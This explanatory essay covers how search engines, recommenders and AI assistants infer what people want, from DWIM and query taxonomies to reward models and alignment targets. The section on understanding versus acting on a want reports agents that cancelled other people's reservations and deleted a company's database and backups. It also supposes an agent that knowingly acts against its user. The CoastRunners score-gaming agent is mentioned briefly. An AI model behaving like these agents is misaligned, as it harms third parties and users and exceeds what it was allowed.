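# Inferring What People Want from Search and Usage Data, and Whether AI Systems Will Understand It

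## What systems observe about people and what they try to infer

Search engines, recommendation services and AI assistants record what people do with them. Their operators use those records to estimate what people want, such as which page a searcher hoped to find, which film a viewer would enjoy, or what kind of answer would help someone with a task. The estimate then affects what the person sees next. Operators have to infer wants from behaviour because few people state them in full. A search query is often only a few words long, and a viewer scrolling through a list of films states nothing at all. Researchers in information retrieval (the study of search systems), economics and machine learning have all worked on this kind of inference, with different data and different ideas of what a want is.

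### What the logs contain

*Usage data* means records of what people do with a system, such as queries, clicks, viewing time, follow-up messages, ratings, and edits. The form of these records depends on the service.

At 19:02, a woman in Leeds with a dripping tap types "kitchen tap dripping" into a search engine on her phone. The engine logs her words, the time, her language, her rough location, the type of device, and the ten links and map on the results page, in order. It also records that she clicked the third link, returned eight seconds later, then clicked the fifth link and did not return. A real Google dataset called Glue contains nearly all of these fields, along with how long the user hovers over results and any spelling correction to the query, according to the court's opinion on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google (U.S. District Court for the District of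 Columbia, 2025). No field records what the woman wanted. She might have wanted to mend the tap herself, find a plumber, or learn whether a drip can wait until Monday.

Unlike a search log, which starts with a person's request, a recommendation log starts with what the system offers. Later that evening she opens a video app, which records the twelve videos on her home screen and their positions. She scrolls past one about replacing a tap cartridge and watches 11 of the 14 minutes of a programme about botched kitchen renovations. The videos she ignored matter as much as the one she watched, but the operator can learn from a skip only if the video was on her screen.

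The next morning she asks an AI assistant how to replace the cartridge and gets seven steps. She replies that the instructions assume two handles and her tap has one, gets a corrected answer, and never writes again. The conversation log holds the full text from both sides, the times, and usually an account identifier. It would also hold a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but she gave neither. The log contains much more information than a click, since she explained her purpose in her own words. But her silence at the end is equally consistent with her having fixed the tap and having called a plumber.

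Companies rarely publish such logs, so outside researchers rely heavily on one public collection. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected the transcripts along with IP addresses, browser versions and accepted languages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses a later, larger version, which after cleaning held 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashed IP addresses (codes that hide an address but stay the same each time it appears). That is about 1.4 conversations per address, and an address only roughly identifies a person, so the collection is a weak source on anyone's long-term habits. The paper's own analysis excludes everything from September 2024 onward, because the later data has huge spikes of traffic that is mostly not conversation.

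WildChat's users are unusual. The service needed no login and lacked the usual limits on use, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have drawn people from countries where ChatGPT is banned, or people testing how much explicit content the model would produce. Some users entered personal details despite knowing that their chats would be public. WildChat is still probably the best public dataset of its kind, but applying its figures to other people requires extrapolation.

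### Names for what people want

*User intent* is what a person is trying to get done with a particular query or request. The woman in the Leeds case was presumably trying to stop the drip, at least by the time she reached the assistant.

*Implicit feedback* is behaviour that an operator reads as a judgement although the person did not give it as one. Her return from the third link after eight seconds is an example, if the search engine counts it against that page. So is her message about the handle, if the assistant's developers count it as a complaint. A thumbs-down would be explicit feedback. Implicit feedback has to be interpreted, and people who do this by hand disagree. For *WildFeedback* (2024), annotators looked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in users' messages. Their agreement was 70.0 for satisfaction and only 54.1 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance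 agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Often there is no follow-up message to interpret. Most of the million conversations in the first release of WildChat consist of a single request and a single answer.

*Engagement* is the amount of use a system gets, measured by clicks, time, replies or return visits. It appeals to operators largely because they can count it easily, but whether more of it is good depends on the service. Google writes in *Ten things we know to be true* that its goal is to have people leave its website as quickly as possible. A visit of a few seconds can be a complete success for a search engine, while the same visit to a video app looks like a failure.

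Four more terms distinguish preferences by the evidence behind them. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, either when asked or when giving an instruction, as when the woman ticks a box in the video app to ask for practical repair videos. A *revealed preference* is what an observer takes her to want because she chose it, and her eleven minutes with the botched kitchens suggest one. A *considered preference* is what she would want after reflection and with the relevant facts. Nobody can observe it directly, and it may differ from what she asked for, since on reflection she might decide that a silly programme was what she needed after a day with a leaking tap. An *inferred preference* is the system's own estimate, based on any kind of data, such as a probability of 0.8 that she would finish another renovation video. Her stated, revealed and considered preferences can all differ,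 and researchers disagree about which of them the system should try to estimate.

### From correcting typos to rating answers

People wanted machines that could look past literal input before the web existed. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Warren Teitelman traces his own interest to 1960, when a Fortran compiler rejected his program with an error message saying he had misspelled DIMENSION. He thought that if the compiler could recognize the word he meant, it should have accepted it and continued. Years later, he was working on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, and he realized that any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing. So he built a facility called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", into the version of the Lisp programming language at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. He dates it to 1970, while Xerox's *Interlisp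 Reference Manual* (1983) dates it to 1968.

Lisp normally stopped with an error when it encountered a name it did not recognise. With DWIM switched on, it compared the unknown name with a list of known ones and computed how much each differed, allowing for common slips such as doubled or swapped letters. If the best match was close enough, DWIM corrected the name, printed a notice and let the program continue. If the match was looser, it showed the user its guess and asked for approval. The list favoured functions that the user often called, so usage data already played a part. Interlisp, the system that grew out of this work, also let users choose between a "trusting" mode, which made most corrections immediately, and a "cautious" mode, which asked first.

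They reported in their manual that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction, though they gave no count. They argued that an occasional bad guess was tolerable because an error had already happened, so the user would have had to step in anyway, and an UNDO command could reverse the change. The one exception they allowed was a mistaken correction that set off a destructive computation before anyone could interrupt it, which they said they had not yet seen. Interlisp's *Medley for the Novice* warns that DWIM might take an unfamiliar hyphenated name such as MY-FUNCTION for an instruction to subtract FUNCTION from MY. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who learned to program on a Lisp machine with a DWIM command, recalls in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* that it worked surprisingly often.

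By its developers' own description, though, DWIM dealt with mistakes that another programmer could fix without knowing what the program was for. In a 2000 interview reproduced in the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*, the Google co-founder described a much broader goal, an ultimate search engine that "would understand exactly what you wanted" and give you the right thing. He called this artificial intelligence and said Google was "nowhere near" it. On its corporate site, Google (2005) quoted him as hoping for an engine that would understand what you *mean* and return what you *want*. By 2012, in MIT Technology Review's *Three Clues to Google's Future from CEO Larry Page*, he was speaking of "whatever your need is". Understanding what a query means is different from identifying what the searcher wants or needs. A search engine can parse "kitchen tap dripping" perfectly and still be unable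 to determine whether the searcher needs a spanner or a plumber.

Google's first advance on the problem, PageRank, ranked pages by the links that other pages made to them. It relied on the judgement of people who write web pages and used no data about searchers. The district court's opinion describes a Google system called Navboost, which uses searchers' clicks to rank pages. One witness likened it to a giant table of past queries and the clicks that followed them. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect that much data.

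A table of past clicks is of little use for queries that few people have typed before. For those, Google has a neural network called RankEmbed, which can match a query to a page even when they share few words. It learns from search logs and from scores that human raters give to results. According to testimony at the trial, it needed a hundredth of the data behind earlier ranking models and still returned better results, so the quality of results depends on more than the volume of clicks. The court nonetheless found the user data valuable enough to order Google to share the data behind both Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors.

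Ratings can also teach a machine something that no one knows how to write down. Mitchell describes an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips from people who watched short clips of its attempts and picked the one that looked best. She also quotes the writer Brian Christian, who found it easy to imagine replacing "backflip" with "helpfulness". Mitchell thought this underestimated the difficulty, because what counts as helpful or kind depends heavily on context. Developers of AI assistants nonetheless used ratings to train them.

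### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *pre-training*, developers run it over enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and after each prediction adjust the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but has no particular tendency to help the person typing. *Post-training* is meant to make it helpful. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same request. They use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a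 lead of 2 points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use rewards that need no rater, such as whether code passes its tests.

The score estimates what raters approve of when they compare two answers. The woman with the tap was not one of the raters, and she won't know whether the answer was good until she turns the water back on.

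The district court found that Google does not use click and query data to pre-train its Gemini models because it judged the benefit too small for the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies did not use such data for pre-training either. Google does use some "Search data" in post-training the model that writes its AI summaries of search results, but the evidence did not establish what kind of data or how much.

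### Understanding a want and acting on it

A system can form an accurate model of what a person wants without acting on it. This could hardly happen with DWIM, because its guess about the misspelled word was also the correction. But a larger system, such as a video service, might correctly predict that the woman in Leeds will watch another renovation programme tonight and wish tomorrow that she had gone to bed. If its engineers built it to rank videos by expected viewing time, it will still put the programme at the top of her screen. Collecting more data about her would make the prediction of regret more accurate but wouldn't change the ranking.

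When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) does something its user plainly would not have wanted, it is often hard to tell whether the agent failed to understand what the user wanted or understood and acted against it anyway. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) discusses an agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations, and another that hit a problem in a routine task and ended up deleting a company's database along with the backups. The paper attributes such cases mainly to agents not grasping the unstated conditions that any ordinary person would take for granted. That may be right, but the outcomes alone can't establish it. The gym agent may not have known that its user would object. Or it might have correctly predicted the objection if asked beforehand, and cancelled the reservations anyway because its training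 had rewarded getting the task done.

Asking a model beforehand what its user would mind is an easy but imperfect check, since its answer may not reflect what drives its behaviour during a task. The check is still worth doing because ignorance and disregard need very different remedies. An agent that doesn't know what its user would mind needs better information or the habit of asking. If it knows and goes ahead anyway, the developers have to change what its training rewards. Researchers disagree sharply about whether greater intelligence would make that change unnecessary.

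## Choosing which kind of want to infer

Anyone who builds a system to infer what people want must first decide which kind of want to infer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six candidates: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, and values. Gabriel mostly considered one person dealing with one AI agent, and even then the six can lead to quite different actions.

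Suppose the woman in Leeds tells her assistant on Sunday that she wants to be asleep by eleven on work nights. On Tuesday she watches short clips until one in the morning. Then she asks the assistant, which can see her viewing history, for "something good to watch".

### Instructions and intentions

An assistant that follows instructions will suggest a film, because the woman asked for something to watch. Anyone can check that she got it. Gabriel argues that the trouble with instructions is that they can be taken too literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant that took "good" literally might suggest an acclaimed three-hour war film. The woman's remark on Sunday was arguably an instruction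 too, and an assistant that always followed the latest instruction would abandon a plan whenever she was tired and asked for something else.

An assistant that aims at her intention tries to work out what she meant. At one in the morning she probably meant something light and fairly short, on a service she already pays for. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work hard on this, since an agent that grasps intentions would know without being told that it shouldn't destroy property while running an errand. This is hard because people rely on shared culture and institutions to fill in what they leave unsaid. But people also form intentions that are misinformed, irrational or harmful, so the assistant could understand her intention exactly and still help her stay up until three.

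### Revealed preferences

A system that aims at revealed preferences would look at the clips someone watched that evening and offer more. Gabriel grants that this has practical advantages: the data is available, the system can react without waiting for instructions, and economists have studied the method for decades.

Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe, and he wanted a theory that used only prices and purchases. His central condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires a shopper's choices to be consistent. Suppose she buys bundle *x* at prices *p* when she could have afforded a different bundle *y* (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*). Her purchase reveals that she prefers *x* to *y*. If she buys *y* at other prices *q*, then *x* must have been too expensive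 for her at those prices (*q·x* > *q·y*). Later theorists showed that if her choices also contain no cycles among three or more bundles, an economist can describe her as maximising a utility function. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice of training language models on people's comparisons back to this theory.

The axiom doesn't imply that what she buys is good for her. Economists who use choices to measure welfare have to add that assumption, which Amartya Sen attacked in "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973) and "Rational Fools" (1977). He objected that economists used "preference" to mean both what a person chooses and what makes her better off. People also choose out of habit, or out of what Sen called commitment, when they do what they think they ought to even though they expect another available option to leave them better off. If the woman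 had promised to stay awake until her daughter got home, her viewing log might look the same. Sen also thought that one ranking of options was not enough to describe a person, since people can rank their own possible rankings, as the woman does if she prefers clips to sleep but wishes she didn't.

Gabriel adds that many different reward functions (numerical statements of how much someone values each outcome) fit the same behaviour, and that people rarely face some of the choices that matter most, such as those in emergencies. He also notes that some people want things that harm them, or want to control how others live. Following Sen's later work, he points out that people with few opportunities may come to expect little, so a system that learned from their choices would keep offering them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences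 are not enough.

The economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choices as evidence while discarding the misleading ones. In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), they describe each choice by the options and the conditions around it, such as the time of day or the order of a list. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, under any of the conditions that the analyst admits. If she picks sleep over clips on Sunday and clips over sleep on Tuesday, the rule doesn't rank them. The analyst may discard choices to get a ranking, but only with independent evidence that the person misread her situation. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which doesn't show that he wanted the car to hit him.

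Tuesday may have been a mistake of this sort. If the app started each clip automatically and she thought it was still half past eleven, an analyst could discard those two hours. If she knew the time and kept watching, her regret the next morning wouldn't be enough reason to discard them, and the analyst would have to leave the conflict unresolved. That seems to me like honest welfare economics, but a recommender still has to choose what to show her.

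The company that would discard a mistaken choice may also have caused it, for instance by switching on autoplay. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) extends this worry to systems that shape the preferences they then observe, and argues that satisfying a preference a platform has induced is different from helping someone flourish.

### Informed preferences, interests and values

Gabriel's fourth candidate, the woman's informed preference, is close to a considered preference, and it would exclude choices that rest on missing facts or bad reasoning. But no one can confirm the system's estimate of it from a log. Information also doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. The woman probably knows what tiredness is like, and she still wanted the clips on Tuesday. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including a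 self-destructive one.

An assistant that serves her interests would tell her to go to bed. One argument for this target, from Gabriel, is that people disagree less about the ingredients of a good life, such as health, security and friendship, than about what it is rational to want. Such an assistant also wouldn't help her harm herself. But an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, as theft sometimes is, and knowing people's interests isn't enough to decide trade-offs between them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when a system may resist what a person says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The assistant could be right that she needs sleep but still misjudge what is good for her, if the late evening is the only time she has to herself.

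With values as the target, the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours a version of this because principles can combine the other candidates. For example, principles could let people direct their assistants freely unless someone else would get hurt, and could also protect animals and people not yet born. The difficulty is deciding which principles to use and who gets to choose them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to be put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, under which values are the criteria a person uses to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to something else. A developer could apply this definition. If the woman were asked what she looks for in a good evening, she might mention laughing, or not being rushed, and the assistant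 could recommend accordingly.

### Norms for the assistant's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target. In decision theory, a preference only ranks two options. It leaves out the reasons and values from which people construct it. In the paper's model, a person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. On Tuesday, the clips rate higher on amusement and bed rates higher on rest. The log records only her decision, so a system that learns from it may mispredict what she would do on holiday, when rest matters less.

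People sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. A reward function that gives each option a single number can't represent this, because either one number is higher or the two are equal. The problem also arises in practice. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study with two experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

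Preferences also change. When someone learns a relevant fact, an assistant can reasonably go by her newer preference. But when her tastes drift, or an addictive product alters them, the newer preference is no better informed than the old one. An assistant that serves whatever she wants now may also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that it is unclear which of a person's preferences over different time horizons should have authority.

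Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that developers should train a system to follow the norms of its role. For a general assistant, these include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to her, putting her values ahead of a passing request, and respecting other people. On Tuesday, such an assistant might mention Sunday's plan once, offer a twenty-minute comedy or the option of stopping, and not press her further. A sleep coach she had hired could fairly push harder. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) likewise argues that the norms people apply to a chatbot depend on its relationship to them, so a reply that would be out of place from one chatbot may be appropriate from one acting as a tutor or financial adviser.

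This is less of a break with current practice than it sounds. Raters who compare answers for a developer usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take these judgements as evidence about norms. They also accept that optimising for preferences can work in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to trade cost against quality.

A defender of preferences can reply that relying on norms brings back the original problem. To respect the woman's values, the assistant has to work out whether Sunday's plan expressed one or was a passing resolution, and it can judge this only from her words and behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that assistants must still learn each user's preferences. The norms also get their authority from people's agreement, which the defender can describe as a considered preference about how assistants should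 behave. The philosopher Cameron Pattison defends preference-based training more generally. He counts its lack of fixed principles and its continual updating as strengths, because developers can reduce obvious harms without first agreeing on an ideal.

The reply shows that role norms don't remove the need for inference. It doesn't show that preferences are enough, because a complete record of what the woman preferred on Sunday and on Tuesday wouldn't contain a rule for choosing between them, so someone has to supply one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate that rule. But a video company left to define its own role might choose entertainment, and its system would then show her more clips.

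### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) offers some evidence on how much people would agree on if they did negotiate. It analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents had to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and describe in two to five sentences the traits it should always show and anything they didn't want to see. Their answers averaged 40 words.

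One researcher coded all the answers using an adapted list of human values, marking whether each respondent wanted a value, opposed it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.49 out of 1, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A language model also coded the answers, and nine of its ten most frequent values matched the researcher's.

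Respondents most often asked for truthfulness (49%), followed by warmth or friendly help (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%). They disagreed about some traits. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Among all respondents, 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This gives some support to an assistant that mentions bedtime once and then drops it.

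These shares measure what came to mind in a short answer. The 51% who didn't ask for truthfulness may have taken it for granted, so the low figures are weak evidence of disagreement. The open conflicts over human-likeness and guardrails are much better evidence, as are the differences in what people meant by truth. Most who asked for it used plain words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some wanted every side of a question so they could judge for themselves, others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group appealed to science or peer review. Some wanted unpopular claims that they thought political correctness suppressed. They could see an assistant that followed expert consensus as a censor, even though it would please the people who asked for reliable sources or consensus.

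Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale doubt that a single reward model could capture all this, which seems right where the demands conflict. They also suggest that models' persistent factual errors show that current methods fail to identify what people want, but a developer may know that users want accuracy and still be unable to deliver it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, uses finer categories that separate factual truth, honesty and admitting uncertainty. Finer categories help only if the system can tell which one a person has in mind, and people seldom say, just as the woman in Leeds didn't explain whether "good" meant acclaimed, soothing or short.

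## Working out the intent behind a search query

A search engine has to infer what someone is trying to do from a few words, before she has clicked on anything. This means working out both the kind of task, such as reading about a subject or getting to a particular site, and which of several meanings of her words she intends.

### Navigational, informational and transactional queries

In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Andrei Broder, who had worked at the search engine AltaVista, argued that people often search the web for something other than information, contrary to what researchers had assumed before the web. He divided queries into three classes. People use *navigational* queries, such as "american airlines home", to reach a particular site; *informational* queries, such as "normocytic anemia", to read what one or more pages contain; and *transactional* queries to do something on a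 site, such as buy a clock or download a song. The classes call for different results pages. Stanford NLP Group's *User query needs* explains that only the first result matters to someone looking for Lufthansa's home page, while someone reading about leukemia usually has to piece together information from several pages.

Broder estimated the shares of navigational, informational and transactional queries in two ways. In 2001 he showed a pop-up survey to random AltaVista users, about a tenth of whom responded, and got 3,190 usable returns. In these, 24.5% said they wanted a specific site they already had in mind. He couldn't find a simple question that separated informational from transactional queries, so he compared 200 queries with the searchers' descriptions of what they were after. He put transactional queries at about 36%, which left 39% as informational. He also classified 400 queries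 from AltaVista's log by reading them, and got 20% navigational, 48% informational and 30% transactional. The survey's respondents were not typical searchers, since sexual queries made up about 12% of the log but under 1% of the survey. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

In 2004 Daniel Rose and Danny Levinson refined the scheme. They renamed the transactional class "resource" and divided informational queries by what the searcher wanted, such as the answer to a specific question, advice, a list of candidates, or somewhere to obtain a real-world product or service. "Kitchen tap dripping" could be a request for advice or an attempt to find a plumber, but Broder's scheme puts both in a single informational class. They labelled about 1,500 AltaVista queries and found that 61–63% were informational, 11–15% navigational and 21–27%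 resource. They thought that most searches for a person's name were not navigational, since someone who types a film star's name rarely has one site in mind. This may partly explain their lower navigational share.

Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, turned the classes into rules that a program could apply to 1.5 million queries from the search engine Dogpile. Company names and ".com" indicated a navigational query, and words such as "lyrics" or "download" indicated a transactional one. The program labeled the remaining 81% of queries informational. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 74% of a sample of 400. This was only a modest improvement over labeling every query informational, which would have been right about 65% of the time by their corrected estimate. The researchers attributed most of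 the errors to queries with more than one plausible intent, such as "oreo", and suggested that search engines assign probabilities to such queries.

### Whether people can label other people's queries

These accuracy figures depend on human labels being correct. To test that assumption, Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues asked 11 academics to label their own recent Google queries, then had outsiders label the same ones (*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, 2013). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. On Broder's three classes, the outsiders agreed with one another at only 0.29 and with the searchers at 0.09. The outsiders agreed with the searchers much more on a query's topic (0.42) and on whether its results should depend on location (0.41).

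The wording of the queries often gave the outside labellers few clues to what searchers wanted. Searchers had wanted pictures for 33 of the queries, but none of these contained a word like "image" or "picture". Agreement among the labellers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On whether a query depended on the date, their agreement score was 0.48 with one another but only 0.14 with the searchers. The eleven academics in the study are a small and unusual group, but a much larger German study also found serious problems.

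*Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) had two crowdworkers label each of 49,919 queries from a German search portal. At least one crowdworker labelled 39% of the queries transactional, but both chose that label for only 11%. The researchers also surveyed 549 people who had just typed some of the same queries, and the crowdworkers' labels exactly matched the searchers' own answers in 11% of cases. This doesn't prove that the crowdworkers were wrong, because each query could have several labels, which makes an exact match hard, and some searchers gave odd answers, such as typing "facebook.com" and then saying they had no particular site in mind. Only 260 of the 549 answers passed the researchers' plausibility checks.

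Specialists with clear definitions agree with one another more often. *ORCAS-I* (Alexander, Kusa and de Vries, 2022) reports high consistency between annotators on a scheme that divides informational queries into those seeking a fact, those asking how to do something, and the rest. But specialists can agree because they apply the same rule, which may not reflect what the searcher had in mind.

### Evidence beyond the words

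A search engine usually has more information than the query alone. It has the searcher's approximate location, so it can list plumbers in Leeds for someone in Leeds. It may also have the searcher's earlier queries from the same session, and it can use data on what other people clicked after typing the same words.

*Click entropy* measures how widely those clicks spread. For a query *q*,

H(q) = −Σ P(p | q) log₂ P(p | q)

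where P(p | q) is the share of clicks that went to page *p*, and the sum runs over every page that anyone clicked. If 95 of 100 clicks go to one page and 5 to another, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If clicks split evenly among four pages, it is 2 bits. Dou, Song and Wen (2007), in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*, used the measure to study when it helps to tailor results to individuals. They found that it helps only for some queries. *Effectiveness of personalized search* (2007), a blog post about their work, gives the reason: if almost everyone clicks the same top result, that result may already be ideal.

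Low click entropy is good evidence that a query is navigational. Among queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, both of Lewandowski's crowdworkers had labeled the query navigational in 81% of cases, and neither had done so in under 5% of cases. Part of that concentration of clicks comes from position bias, people's tendency to click whatever is at the top.

High click entropy is harder to interpret. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, compared people's clicks with their explicit judgements of which results were relevant. The two varied together, but they also found that clicks spread across more results for other reasons, including changes in the results, the quality of the results and the searcher's task. For example, a student who opens six pages about leukemia raises the query's entropy even though its meaning is clear.

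A query can also be ambiguous across the population even when each person means the same thing by it every time. Dumais (2016) gives "SIGIR" as an example. When she types it, she wants the site of an information retrieval conference. Stuart Bowen, who oversaw American reconstruction spending in Iraq, would want the site of his own office, which had the same initials. A search engine can therefore identify which site a person wants from their own past clicks, but not from the spread of everyone's clicks.

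### One query with three meanings

Suppose the woman in Leeds had kept searching instead of opening the video app, and had read that her tap might need a new part. A few minutes after "kitchen tap dripping", she types "replacement cartridge", which could mean printer ink, a water filter or the valve inside a tap. Say the engine estimates from past clicks that 70% of people who type it want ink, 20% a filter and 10% a tap part. It would show her ink based on those *prior probabilities*.

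Her earlier query changes the estimate. Suppose that, in the logs, a search about a dripping tap comes shortly before this one for 1 in 1,000 people who want ink, 4 in 1,000 who want a filter, and 60 in 1,000 who want a tap part. Using Bayes' rule, the engine multiplies each prior by the matching rate, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.0075.

| Meaning | Prior | Rate of earlier query | Product | Updated probability |
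|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer ink | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 9% |
| Water filter | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 11% |
| Tap part | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.0060 | 80% |

The engine still has to decide what to show. Suppose she will look at only three results, and each page on the right subject has a 70% chance of giving her what she needs, independently of the others. If all three pages are about taps, the chance of success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3³), or about 78%. With two pages about taps and one about water filters, it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.107 × 0.7, or about 80%. One page for each meaning gives only 70%. Two tap pages and one filter page work best, even though they don't help the 9% who want ink, because a third tap page would mostly help people whom the first two had already helped.

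Covering several meanings on purpose is called *result diversification*. It stops helping once the engine is sure enough of one meaning. If the searcher rewords her query to "single lever tap cartridge" and the probability that she wants a tap part rises to 98%, three tap pages give her about a 95% chance of finding a useful page. Swapping one for a filter page lowers that chance to 91% or less. The calculation assumes that one good page is enough, which is wrong for someone comparing prices. An engine can cover several tasks as well as several meanings. Broder described engines that would respond to "San Francisco" with links to hotel bookings, a map and the weather.

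Verberne and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of each intent by counting clicks on different types of result, though rare queries again have too few clicks for this to work. A search engine can also use a person's longer history or ask what they mean. Even a well-mixed page of results is a compromise. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) use the term "potential for personalization" for the gap between results meant to satisfy everyone and results suited to each person.

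### Language models as labellers

A language model can label a query that nobody has typed before, so it might help where there are no click counts. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the ORCAS-I labeller, a program in which hand-written rules vote on each query. The test set was 1,000 queries from a Bing collection whose queries average 3.25 words. Specialists had labelled the test queries with Broder's classes. *Precision* is the share of the queries given a label that should have it, and *recall* is the share of the queries that should have the label that were given it. F1 combines the two.

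The rules averaged a precision of 0.865, a recall of 0.701 and an F1 of 0.743 across the classes. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, reached its best F1, only 0.693, when the prompt gave definitions and typical keywords. Adding worked examples of reasoning lowered it to 0.667. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.377 from definitions alone. After further training on 60,000 queries labelled by the rules, it reached 0.769, with higher recall than the rules but lower precision. Alexander and de Vries still preferred the rules, which took ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while the model took almost twelve hours on a specialised chip. Both models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, so newer ones may well beat the rules, although no model can recover what a searcher left out of a three-word query.

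People write more to assistants, and they ask for things that Broder's classes don't cover. *Search Arena* (2025) sorts requests to search-enabled assistants into nine categories, including factual lookup, recommendation, guidance and creative generation. Human annotators labelled 100 requests and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 on the main intent, or 0.79 when a match on either of the top two counted. On the top-two measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels at 0.812 over 150 requests in English, Russian and Chinese, so the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. None of these figures measures how well the labels match what the person asking had in mind, which Verberne's outsiders judged badly.

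Models now help to write the categories too. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, combined categories that a language model derived from WildChat with a list from product managers. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation, with three others as context. The researchers kept revising its instructions as long as its labels improved on one set of examples without getting worse on the test set. The test set is therefore a weaker check, because the researchers also used it to decide which revisions to keep.

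Researchers also choose how many categories to use. *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) starts with thirty and merges them into twenty and then ten. Some of its categories are tasks, such as generating code, and others are subjects, such as relationships, so a request for a poem to win back a boyfriend fits at least two. Researchers still use Broder's division alongside these longer lists, and *WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates language models on information-seeking, takes it as background for its own scheme.

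An assistant can also split one question into several searches. If someone asks "Can I change a tap cartridge myself or should I get someone in?", it might search separately for the steps, the tools and what plumbers charge in Leeds. This resembles diversification, except that the person gets one answer assembled from the results. The assistant chooses these searches by guessing the person's intent. If no search covers how to turn off the water, the answer may leave it out, even though a labeller would correctly label the question as guidance. Accuracy at labelling is therefore a poor measure of how well a system splits questions.

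### When the guess was wrong

A search engine detects its mistakes mainly from what the searcher does next. If it had shown the woman only ink cartridges, she would probably have repeated the query with "tap" added. A quick second query that repeats most of the first one's words is fairly good evidence that the first search failed. But people also change their queries after a successful search. She moved from "kitchen tap dripping" to "replacement cartridge" because she had learned the part's name from a page, and an engine that treated every new query as a sign of failure would score that page lower.

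Leaving without a click, or *abandonment*, is even harder to interpret. The searcher may have found nothing useful, or she may have found the answer on the results page itself, which researchers call *good abandonment*. Jansen and colleagues include a category for such searches, such as typing a word to check its spelling or a conference paper's title to find its page numbers.

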